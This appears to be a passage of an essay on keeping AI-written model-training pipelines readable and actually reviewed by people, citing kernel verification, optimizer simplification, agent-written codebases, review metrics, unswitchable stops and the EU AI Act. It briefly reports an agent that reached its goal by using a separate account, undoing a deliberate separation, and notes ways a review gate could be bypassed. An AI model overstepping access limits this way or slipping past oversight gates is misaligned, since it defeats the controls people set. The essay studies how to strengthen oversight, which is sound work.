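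Other faults depend on timing. A GPU runs thousands of threads at once, and if one thread reads a number while another is replacing it, the result depends on which acts first. This fault, called a data race, may never show up on the chip the reviewers use for testing.

A mathematical proof can cover every input and every order of events. Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels*, presented the first tool for proving that two GPU kernels are equivalent. A year later, Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *LARK*, had AI agents prove kernels equivalent to their PyTorch versions:

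- People define in Lean, once for each GPU language, what every operation does, and check the definitions against real chips.
- A fixed program translates the kernel into those definitions.
- AI agents write a proof that the kernel has no data races and gives the same result as the PyTorch version. Lean checks every step, so a mistake by an agent produces a failed proof instead of a false certificate.

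With Claude Opus 5.5 writing the proofs, LARK verified all five kernels that combined several operations, using about 107 million input tokens for each. It also verified nine of ten kernels adapted from popular open-source projects and found a data race in the tenth. The race was harmless because the program discarded the number it had read, so comparing outputs could not have revealed it. When the researchers deliberately broke working kernels in 42 ways, LARK rejected every broken version.

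The proofs have important gaps. LARK treats numbers as exact, so rounding still needs tests, and it can't detect a kernel that writes outside its own memory. It also rejects kernels that use the number format bf16, 8-bit numbers or asynchronous operations. These are common in the fastest training code, so LARK may reject the kernels a company most wants to exempt.

In *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe*, Browne, Lee and Salvi (2026) dealt with rounding by writing proofs about actual 32-bit numbers. Claude Opus 5 proved equivalence for all 30 of their kernels. These proofs covered a version of each kernel that runs one step at a time, so each kernel needed a separate proof that its parallel threads don't interfere with one another. Opus 5 completed both proofs for 22 kernels.

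This stricter method caught a softmax kernel by GPT-5.6 Terra that ignored NaN ("not a number"), the value a computer produces after an impossible calculation. Engineers often discover that a run has gone wrong when they see a NaN, so a kernel that hides it could waste a lot of computing time. Reviewers can now reasonably ask for a proof whenever the tools support a kernel, but they should still run the tests.

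### Searching freely and simplifying afterwards

Sometimes a component is hard to read only because an automated search left its code messy, as with the optimizer Lion. Chen, Liang and colleagues found Lion by starting from the widely used optimizer AdamW, randomly changing its code, and keeping the versions that trained small models best (*Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, 2023). Each search produced 200,000 to 300,000 programs.

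The winning program had 21 statements, including `v968 = v - v` and `lr = tan(1.4572199583053589)`. An automatic check removed the statements that had no effect on the result, leaving 12. The researchers then deleted two functions that made no noticeable difference to training. Three lines divided a number by its size, and the researchers replaced them with a single function that returns the number's sign.

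They also merged two averaging steps. If g is the current gradient and v is a running average of earlier ones, the search had found roughly this:

```
m     = 0.1·g + 0.9·v
new v = 1.1·m - 0.1·g
```

Substituting the first line into the second gives `new v = 0.01·g + 0.99·v`, an ordinary running average. The final program has six statements. It blends the current gradient with the average, keeps only the sign of the result, and moves every weight by the same small amount in the opposite direction. It also shrinks the weights slightly. A reviewer can check a case by hand. If the gradient is 0.3 and the average is −0.02, the blend is 0.1 × 0.3 − 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.012, so the weight goes down.

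Chen and colleagues saw no loss of quality when they deleted the extra functions, but gave no figures for that step. The short version raised accuracy on image recognition by up to two percentage points over AdamW, and in one image experiment it matched AdamW with a fifth of the compute. On their largest language dataset, its prediction error was no lower than the standard optimizer's. An exception for the 21-statement version would have been pointless, since the short, readable version apparently lost nothing.

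*Primer* (So, Mańke and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar search for a better Transformer, the standard neural network design for language models. The search produced a program of about 50 instructions, but the paper traces most of the gain to two changes. One squares the output of the ReLU activation function, and the other lets the attention mechanism combine each position in the text with the two before it. The table shows the factor by which each version reduced the compute needed to match an ordinary Transformer.

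| Training text and setup | Full Primer | Two changes only |
|---|---|---|
| News sentences, original software, Google chips | 2.12 | 2.34 |
| News sentences, original software, Nvidia chips | 2.13 | 2.03 |
| News sentences, different software | 1.72 | 1.75 |
| Web pages, longer run | 1.91 | 1.90 |
| Books, longer run | 1.81 | 1.98 |

Keeping only two of the changes preserved essentially all of the gain. Some of the others did nothing, such as multiplying values by −1.12, and one generally made the model worse. The researchers had already dropped several of these from the "full" version in the larger tests. Their biggest comparison, with 1.9 billion parameters, used a nearly full version, so it doesn't show whether the two changes would have been enough at that size.

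People did the simplifying in both projects. Nobody seems to have published a test in which AI agents simplify a training method found by search and measure how much of the gain remains. Agents have done related work, though, such as tidying messy codebases without changing what the programs did, in Trivedi and Schmitt's study. In LARK, an agent restructures each kernel before the main proof, for example by turning 12 separate cases into one block that runs four times, and Lean confirms that the result is the same. Zhang, Nie and colleagues did this to make proofs easier, not to make code readable, but a company could use the same approach and accept only simplifications that provably change nothing. Deletions like those in Lion change the result slightly, so the company would have to test them with training runs instead.

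### Reviewing the specification and leaving the code unread

A company could also have people review a design document and let AI agents write the code from it. *Design Docs Are All You Need* (2026) describes SMART, a library that predicts how fast AI models will run on Google's TPU chips. People edit only its 50 design documents, which total about 9,000 lines. For each new version, agents rewrite the whole library from scratch in 1.5 to 3 hours, for about $100.

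At 300 lines an hour, a person could read all the documents in 30 hours, and later reviews would need to cover only the edits. The documents contain worked examples with exact expected results, which the agents turn into tests. The system also logs where agents struggled to interpret a document, so people can see which passages are vague. Both practices would be useful for training pipelines. If the document for the word-problem pipeline stated that "195 minutes" earns nothing when the answer is 95, the flawed reward function would fail the test made from that example.

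However, SMART's developers can compare its predictions with those of models built and checked by hand, and the results match almost exactly. A new reward script has no such reference, and its design document, like any specification, will cover only the cases its author thought of. Even a proof that the code matches the document wouldn't help if the document were wrong. Zhang, Nie and colleagues cite audits of Lean benchmarks that found missing assumptions and true but meaningless theorems.

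This approach therefore suits code with an obvious right result, such as the parts that load files and save progress. A company could have two different AI systems write such a component from the same document, then compare the two versions' outputs on thousands of inputs. Any disagreement would mean that one version is wrong or that the document is vague. Leaving a reward script unread saves very little time, because the script may be only a few lines long.

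### Why a matrix routine and a reward function differ

The four questions lead to different decisions for different components:

| | Matrix multiplication kernel | Learned data selector | Neural network that sets rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it could change | The speed and accuracy of the arithmetic | What the successor learns from | What the successor learns to aim for |
| Possible limit | Access only to fixed tables of numbers | A cap on how far it can shift each source's share | A cap on its share of the reward |
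| Readable version | A few lines | Written rules, which choose different documents | Usually none |
| Sensible decision | Allow after tests or a proof | Allow with a cap and a published summary | Refuse unless a readable rule decides most of the reward |

People can check an unreadable matrix multiplication kernel by comparing its output with the correct product. A reward function can't be checked this way because it defines what counts as a good reply, so a company that can't read it doesn't fully know what it is training the successor to do. A neural network used as the update rule, such as DiscoRL, raises much the same problem.

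Training also constantly reinforces replies that the reward function scores too highly, whereas nothing in an ordinary run searches for numbers that the kernel multiplies wrongly. A reward network that matches human judgments on 99% of ordinary replies may do much worse on the replies that the successor produces after 1,000 rounds. Tests of the reward network from before the run therefore become less informative as training continues, while a kernel's test results mostly remain valid.

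A complete ban on opaque rewards would still be hard to defend. Companies often train with reward models, neural networks that predict which of two replies people would prefer, because nobody can write a rule for what makes an essay good. If a readable rule can decide the rest of the reward, an exception should cap the reward model's contribution, as with the 0.2 points above. If no such rule exists, people should regularly score fresh replies from the successor during training, and the exception should last only one run.

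### A specimen exception record

The record below covers a fast kernel for attention, the calculation a language model uses to relate each word to earlier ones. The details are invented.

```
EXCEPTION 14: fast attention kernel (1,150 lines)

Owner:        J. Novak, kernel team
Gain:         6% less training time for the whole pipeline than
              with the fastest readable kernel, on H100 chips
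Can change:   attention results and their gradients
Limits:       fixed tables of numbers in and out;
              no access to files or the network
Reference:    attention_plain.py (24 lines), read in full
Evidence:     2,000 tests, including awkward sizes and negative
              values; five short training runs with each version
Not covered:  no proof, because the kernel uses bf16;
              texts longer than 32,000 tokens
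Expires:      1 March 2027, or on any change to the kernel,
              the compiler or the type of chip
On expiry:    return to the fastest readable kernel

EXEMPT SHARE OF THE PIPELINE, INCLUDING THIS EXCEPTION
Code:         1,150 of 30,000 lines (3.8%); limit 5%
Data:         0% chosen by learned selectors; limit 25%
Reward:       0 points from neural networks; limit 0.2 per reply
```

The owner has to answer questions about the kernel and repeat the tests before the exception expires. If the owner leaves the company and nobody takes over, the exception should end. An expiry date also makes the team look again for a readable alternative, which a better compiler or a more capable AI system may have made possible.

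The record needs separate caps for code, data and reward because a single line of code can call a neural network with 100 million weights. The right limits will vary by company, but people should set them before anyone asks for an exception. In this example, the team has 350 lines left. To add another opaque kernel of 600 lines, it first has to make at least 250 exempt lines readable or remove them.

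## Keeping the requirement in force under productivity pressure

A company can adopt a legibility requirement in good faith and still drop it within a few years. As AI systems write code faster, human reading looks slower by comparison, and the managers who could relax the rule are usually also responsible for the schedule. Several teams that write ordinary software have already stopped reading most of their code, and their accounts show which parts of a legibility standard are likely to survive.

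### OpenAI's million-line experiment

In late August 2025, a small team at OpenAI started an empty codebase with the rule that people would write none of the code. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) reports that the company's coding agent, Codex, wrote everything, including tests and documentation. Five months later, the team had about a million lines of code, roughly 1,500 merged pull requests and a product with hundreds of internal users. Lopopolo estimates that writing it by hand would have taken ten times as long.

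The code has a rigid structure. Each area of the product has six layers, from data types up to the user interface, and dependencies between them may run in only one direction. Linters enforce these dependency rules, naming rules and limits on file size, and their error messages include instructions to the agent for fixing the violation. Companies usually put off this kind of architecture until they have hundreds of engineers, but Lopopolo found that agents needed it from the start.

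The team also kept careful documentation. Its first attempt, one big instruction file, soon went stale and left less room in the agent's context for the task. The team replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that points to a folder of design documents, plans and decision logs. Linters check that the links work, and an agent regularly looks for documents that no longer match the code.

Much of this would satisfy a standard that asks for modular, documented and conventionally structured code, but the team did it mainly for agents to read. The codebase is "optimized first for Codex's legibility", and the team accepts code in a style that people dislike if it is correct, maintainable and legible to later agents. In one case the team had the agent write its own version of a common public library, because agents work better with code they can inspect and change. A person who already knew the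 public library would have to learn the agent's version.

People mostly stopped reading the code. They may review pull requests but don't have to, and agents do almost all of the reviewing. A million lines in 1,500 pull requests is about 670 lines each, and each engineer averaged 3.5 pull requests a day. At 300 lines an hour, reading those would have taken each engineer nearly eight hours a day, and more counting the lines that agents wrote and later replaced, so the team could not have read everything and kept its speed.

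At first the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up what they called "AI slop". They couldn't keep up, so they wrote their preferences down as rules. Background agents now look for violations and propose small repairs, most of which take a person less than a minute to review. This is surely a better way to keep code tidy, but the engineers had presumably seen the most code on those Fridays.

Few checks can block a change, because at this volume "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". Lopopolo adds that the policy would be irresponsible for a team with low output. It would also be a bad policy for training code, however much of it agents write, because correcting a fault in a reward script may take another training run, not just another pull request as it would in a product.

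In *Harness Engineering*, Böckeler (2026) notes that all the measures concern internal quality and that the article doesn't describe how the team verifies what the product does. Böckeler also points out that OpenAI has an interest in people believing that AI can maintain code. Lopopolo doesn't know how well the structure will hold up over several years. Still, the experiment is good evidence that a company will keep structure that makes its agents more productive, and that it may at the same time stop having people read the code.

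### From reading code to improving the agent's instructions

Fortune (2026) reported in June that Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, advises people to "find the bottleneck, solve the bottleneck". Once Claude Code was writing the code, review became the bottleneck, so a team of Claude instances with different personas took over reviewing, and a person still approved the result. The next bottlenecks were maintainability and security, and Anthropic now has automated routines for both. Cherny also advises people to build a "skill", a set of reusable instructions, whenever they do a task, so that the agent can do similar tasks later.

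A person who finds a mistake therefore corrects the agent's instructions more often than the code. Anthropic's *The AI-Native SDLC playbook*, a guide for customers, recommends that when Claude makes the same mistake twice, the team add the correction to a file that Claude reads at the start of every session. This works only for mistakes that people notice, and they could easily miss the flawed reward function in the word-problem pipeline.

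By October, Anthropic had reduced the human part further, at least for Claude Code itself. Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, says the goal is for most changes to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author. A classifier determines whether each change needs zero, one or two human approvers. The blogger paddo (2026), in *Claude Reviewing Claude*, adds that changes to billing, the auto-updater and the automated checks always need a person, and that an agent's approval never counts as a person's. Fortune had reported in June that a person still approved changes, although its short summary may have left out exceptions that already existed.

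The team had little choice but to read less. Changes to Anthropic's main codebase rose from about 2,500 a day in May to more than 30,000 in September, and Claude Code's separate codebase is under similar pressure. The results also look good. Between June and September, merged pull requests to Claude Code more than doubled, while the share the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. If merges had exactly doubled and that share had fallen by exactly 40%, the total number of reverts would still have risen by 20%.

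Wang says the team tries to minimize human review time as long as reverts and incidents don't increase. That limit is sensible for a product whose users complain when it breaks. But a company that applied it to training pipelines could eliminate human review without seeing an increase in either, because nobody reverts a reward function that raises the score.

Reverts and incidents are also weak evidence of whether anyone understands the code. Wang lists building shared understanding as the second job of code review, after finding faults. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports the team's claim that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase. That may be fine for a coding tool, but the sign-off gate for a training pipeline exists so that somebody has such a model, at least of the parts that set rewards and choose data.

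### How code gets worse as agents extend it

AI-written code makes a codebase harder to read because there is more of it and each part tends to become more complicated. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, an AI code editor, with similar projects that had not. Developers wrote code much faster after adopting Cursor, but the gain faded within about two months. Code complexity rose by about 40% and warnings from code analyzers by about 30%, and these increases lasted. The study found that the extra complexity contributed to the later slowdown. It covers tools from 2024 and early 2025, so the effect sizes are probably out of date.

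Newer agents still have the problem when they repeatedly extend their own code. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 36 programming problems that grew in stages. In one, the agent first builds a tool that searches Python files for text, then adds support for two more languages, search by code structure, automatic fixes and finally three further languages. At each stage the agent sees only the new specification and the code it has already written, so it has to build on its earlier decisions.

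Orlanski and colleagues measured verbosity, the share of lines that are duplicated or needlessly wordy, and erosion, the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. For erosion, they first gave each function a mass:

```
mass    = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)
erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 / mass of all functions
```

Suppose a reward script has three functions. Two have 16 lines and a complexity of 4, so each has a mass of 4 × √16 = 16. The third has 100 lines and a complexity of 12, so its mass is 12 × √100 = 120. Erosion is the third function's share of the total mass, 120/152 or 79%, and a reader would spend most of their time on that function.

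Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In the search tool, one function grew to 117 lines, with branches for every kind of rule. The agents' code was twice as eroded and 2.3 times as verbose as the human code in 473 open-source Python projects, and its erosion grew five times as fast per stage. The best model, GPT-5.5, also had the least erosion, at 49%, so the problem may shrink as models improve.

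Instructions to write better code lowered the initial verbosity by up to about a third, but the code kept getting worse at the same rate, about 1.3 percentage points per stage. The instructions also raised the cost by 12.1% and lowered correctness by 2.3 points.

A training pipeline that the predecessor extends every cycle is likely to decay in the same way. Each change can look acceptable on its own, so reviewers who see only the latest changes may approve eight of them and end up with a reward script that nobody can follow. A company should therefore measure the whole pipeline at each sign-off and compare it with the version from a year earlier. Linters and regular cleanup, which OpenAI's team used, are more promising than instructions because they don't depend on the agent's judgement. The company should also add these controls early. Böckeler compares adding them to an old codebase with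 running an analyzer on code that has never had one, and "drowning in alerts".

### Losing the people who can read it

People may also stop acquiring the skill a qualified reader needs. In a trial that Anthropic published in January 2026, Shen and Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior developers to learn an unfamiliar Python library, with or without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without it. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, and the assistant didn't make people significantly faster. The quiz came straight after a short exercise, so it can't show how an expert's skill changes over several years. Participants who asked the assistant to explain things did better than those who only had it write the code, which suggests the damage is avoidable.

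Changes in hiring could add to the problem. Wilmers and colleagues found that junior technical positions have made up a smaller share of Anthropic's hiring. By August, its interactive agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Hiring managers increasingly wanted autonomy and judgement, relative to technical knowledge and implementation skill. A company can have good reasons for these choices and still end up, five years later, with hardly any employees who can tell whether a training loop is sound.

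Pilots deliberately keep up their manual flying skills. Reviewers of training code could similarly spend two days every quarter writing a small pipeline by hand, which would take three or four percent of their working year. Junior staff could serve as new readers in the test described above, since they are the least familiar with the team's habits and would learn a lot from it.

### Approving without reading

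Even capable reviewers may stop reading code. Bronsdon (2026), in *My Robot Army*, tells programmers not to read it because "You are slowing your agents down." He makes an exception for critical infrastructure and other code that must not fail, which should include a pipeline that trains a frontier model. But people who have stopped reading all their other code will find it hard to start again for the pipeline.

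Part of the pressure comes from seeing agents idle. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, notes that Anthropic's agents spend more time waiting for people than working, and that the company's study never discusses whether keeping them busy matters to the business. An agent waiting for an answer uses hardly any computing power, but if a team reports waiting time as waste, its reviewers will feel responsible for it.

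Suppose a reviewer can read 1,200 lines a day, and the agents send 2,400. After 20 working days, 24,000 lines are unread, which is another 20 days of reading. The reviewer can tell a manager that the queue is out of control or start approving code faster. A manager sees the queue at once but can't tell from an approval whether anyone read the code. Anthropic's playbook describes this choice for security teams, which companies staffed for the amount of code humans write. When agents write much more, either the queue grows or the company ships code without enough review.

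An AI reviewer's approval makes signing even easier. Cherny said that Claude's reviews catch "pretty much every bug", but Anthropic's analysis of past incidents put the share at about a third. paddo looked at 51 cases where another company's model reviewed a change after Claude. In 45 of them, the second model found at least one bug that held up when Claude checked it, and in 29 it found a serious one. About a quarter of the second models' findings were wrong. The figures are rough, because one large change accounts for 12 of the 29 and some code changed between the two reviews. They are still a good reason to use reviewers from more than one company, and not to sign a pipeline just because one AI system found no problems.

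Agents can also outlast people in an argument. One pull request to Claude Code went through more than 50 rounds of AI review overnight. The team then limited the reviewer to three rounds, after which it asks the author to rethink the change. The same limit would protect human reviewers. If a reader still can't explain a function after the predecessor has rewritten it three times, the team should change the design instead of waiting for the reader to give in.

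### Forty days a year

Competition gives a company a more serious reason to read less. Suppose it trains eight new models a year, and review delays each one by five working days, as in the earlier estimate for reading every changed line once. The total delay is 40 working days, or 56 calendar days. A rival that works equally fast but skips the review would gain 56 days on it every year.

Whether the company can accept this depends on its lead. The table uses an assumed lead of 90 days and the three reading plans from the section on review.

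| Reading plan | Working days per cycle | Calendar days lost per year | Years until a 90-day lead is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything once, 300 lines an hour | 5 | 56 | 1.6 |
| Everything once, 150 lines an hour | 10 | 112 | 0.8 |
| Critical code twice, 10% of the rest once | 1.5 | 17 | 5.4 |

The 90-day lead is only an example. Leads are hard to measure because they vary by benchmark and companies keep their best models private for a while. The table's figures also apply only if all other work stops during a review. If the company can prepare data or test the previous model in the meantime, it loses less.

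The difference between the first and last rows matters more than the exact lead. Reading every line would use up a three-month lead in less than two years, and few managers would accept that for long. Concentrating on the code that sets rewards and selects data would take more than five years to use up the same lead, and many other things will affect the race far more in that time. A company that wants its requirement to last should choose the narrower review from the start. If it promises to read everything, it will probably break the promise under pressure, and people may then cut the reading that matters most.

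Faster development, such as METR found at Anthropic, could reduce the number of years in each row of the last column. If training cycles came twice as often, with the same amount of new code in each, those numbers would halve.

A company that is behind has no lead to use up, so it will feel the most pressure to drop the requirement. It may also believe that its rivals have already stopped reading their pipelines, and it has no way to check. If every leading company reviewed its pipelines for the same number of days, none would lose ground to the others. An agreement to do this would need a way for outsiders to confirm that the reviews took place.

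### Reasons to keep pipelines readable anyway

Some productivity pressures favor readable code. Trivedi and Schmitt found that agents use fewer tokens in well-organized code. OpenAI's team kept its strict layers because they let agents work fast without the design deteriorating. As Böckeler puts it, "what's good for humans is good for AI", at least so far. A company that let its pipelines become disorganized would lose some productivity.

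Agents also need to know the reasons behind a design. A rentierdigital.xyz post about Cherny's five steps of AI adoption describes an agent that finished its task more efficiently by going through a different account. The team had kept the accounts separate for months, and this one change ended that. The agent did not know why the separation mattered. This is a single blog anecdote, but a written reason could have prevented the mistake, and it would help a human reviewer just as much.

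These incentives give a company reason to keep its pipelines readable, but not to have people read them. A company could have well-organized pipelines, with a reason given for every setting, that nobody has looked at in months. Legibility to agents and legibility to people could also diverge, as with OpenAI's private version of a public library. If agents come to work best with a notation that people can't read, the company will have a reason to switch to it.

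Another argument for the requirement is that people contribute ideas to the research as well as checking it. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025), Weston and Foerster propose that companies build AI systems to do research together with people, from the first idea to the experiment, instead of systems that improve themselves alone. They expect this to be both safer and a faster way to make progress. If they are right, researchers need readable pipelines to do their part of the work, because they can't contribute ideas about a training process they don't follow. The argument weakens if people's ideas stop adding much to what the AI systems come up with on their own.

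People who think AI development is moving too fast may also count the delay as a benefit. In the example above, the delay is 56 days, or about 15% of the year. If all the leading companies waited that long, evaluators and governments would have more time to react to each model. But a company that waits alone mostly just loses its lead to a rival, which may be less careful. The delay is also a poor argument for the requirement if reviewers spend it signing things they haven't read, since a simple waiting period would achieve the same.

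### Tracking what people have read and understood

Since a signature doesn't show that anyone read the code, a company needs a measure that does. The Claude Code team already records human approvals per change, human comments and how long each change waits for a person. It does so in order to bring human time down, but the same records could warn a company that its reviewers are disappearing. The more useful number for a training pipeline is the share of changed lines that a person has read and understood:

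```
understood share = changed lines read by someone who then passed a short test
                   / all changed lines
```

The test could be three questions about what the code does with particular inputs, such as what reward it gives "195 minutes" when the correct answer is 95. Someone other than the reader and the predecessor should choose the questions. Without a test, the company would know who had scrolled through the file but not whether they understood it.

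The company should set separate minimums for critical code and the rest, such as 100% and 10%, because a single figure for the whole pipeline would be misleading. Under the narrower reading plan, reviewers read all 3,000 critical lines and 2,700 of the other 27,000, so the overall share is 19% if they pass every test. Suppose the next pipeline has twice as many changed lines, 6,000 of them critical. If reviewers read only half of the critical lines but 8,400 of the easier ones, the overall share is again 19%, even though half of the code that sets rewards and selects data is unread. Opaque components count as unread, and the caps on exceptions limit their number.

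Teams under pressure will try to raise the understood share without doing the work, and may classify fewer files as critical or ask easier questions. The list of critical files should need the same approval as the reward script, and the company should compare the understood share with the detection rate for planted mistakes. If reviewers supposedly understand 100% of the reward code but find only 40% of the mistakes planted in it, the questions are too easy.

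### Stops that the training team cannot switch off

Measuring the understood share has little effect if nothing happens when it falls. The simplest consequence is to block large training runs until the share is back above the minimum. Anthropic's playbook distinguishes a skill, which makes the agent likely to follow a policy, from a hook, a small program that runs before the agent acts and can block the action. The company recommends putting essential hooks in settings that individual engineers can't switch off.

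The playbook's example gate blocks any command that contains the words "deploy" and "production" unless a setting called `RELEASE_APPROVAL` has some value. It is only an illustration, but if a company copied it, any text in that setting would open the gate, and a command worded differently would avoid it. A stop for training runs belongs in the system that assigns processors to jobs, because no large run can start without that system. When people sign, the system stores a digital fingerprint of the exact files, and it later rejects any job whose files don't match.

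Small experiments should stay exempt, because a rule that covered them would stall research and soon be dropped. But a team could then make many small changes that nobody reviews and combine them in a large run. To close this loophole, the system should compare each large run with the last pipeline that people approved, rather than with the most recent version.

Emergencies will happen, and if nobody can override a stop, people will eventually remove it. A named person outside the training team should have the power to override it, and should write down the reason and report every case to the board. If a company made no exceptions in its first eight cycles and three in the next eight, it has a warning that the requirement may be weakening, probably before the quality of its reviews has visibly suffered.

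### Outside audits and legal duties

A company that sets its own minimums can also lower them, so an outside audit of the reading is worth having. It could be much smaller than METR's review of AI acceleration at Anthropic. The auditors would pick some of the past year's pipelines at random, bring their own qualified reader, and check whether that reader and the people who signed off on the pipeline can all correctly answer questions about the reward script. They would also confirm that the approved files are the ones that ran.

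Suppose two of a company's eight yearly pipelines went through without real review. Auditors who examine one pipeline at random have a 25% chance of picking one of the two, and those who examine three have a 64% chance of picking at least one. Auditors need access to the code itself, which companies guard closely. They should also be free to publish the fact that a pipeline failed, even when they can't publish the details.

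The European Union's AI Act already requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU to document how they trained them. Under Annex XI, they must record the key design choices, the rationale and assumptions behind them, and what the model is designed to optimize for. They must also describe where the training data came from and how they selected and filtered it. They have to keep this documentation current and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the duty on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

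These documents contain much of what a reviewer needs from the recipe and the design summary, so a company that already writes them for the AI Office would have less extra work under a legibility requirement. But the annex doesn't require the code to be readable, or anyone to understand the pipeline before training starts. The predecessor could write the whole document. For the word-problem pipeline, the document might truthfully say that the company designed the model to optimize for correct answers, while the code rewards any reply that contains the right digits. The Act lets the Commission request source code when it evaluates a model in certain cases, but someone would have to compare the code with the document to find the difference. The duty applies to models put on the EU market, so a successor that the company uses only for its own research may fall outside it.

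A stronger duty would require a named person to sign the exact version of the pipeline before a large run and to answer an auditor's questions about its reward script and data recipe. Because the duty would apply to every company that sells in the EU, obeying it would not put any of them at a disadvantage to the others. Rivals that stay out of the European market, and companies that train a model but never sell it, could still skip reading their pipelines.
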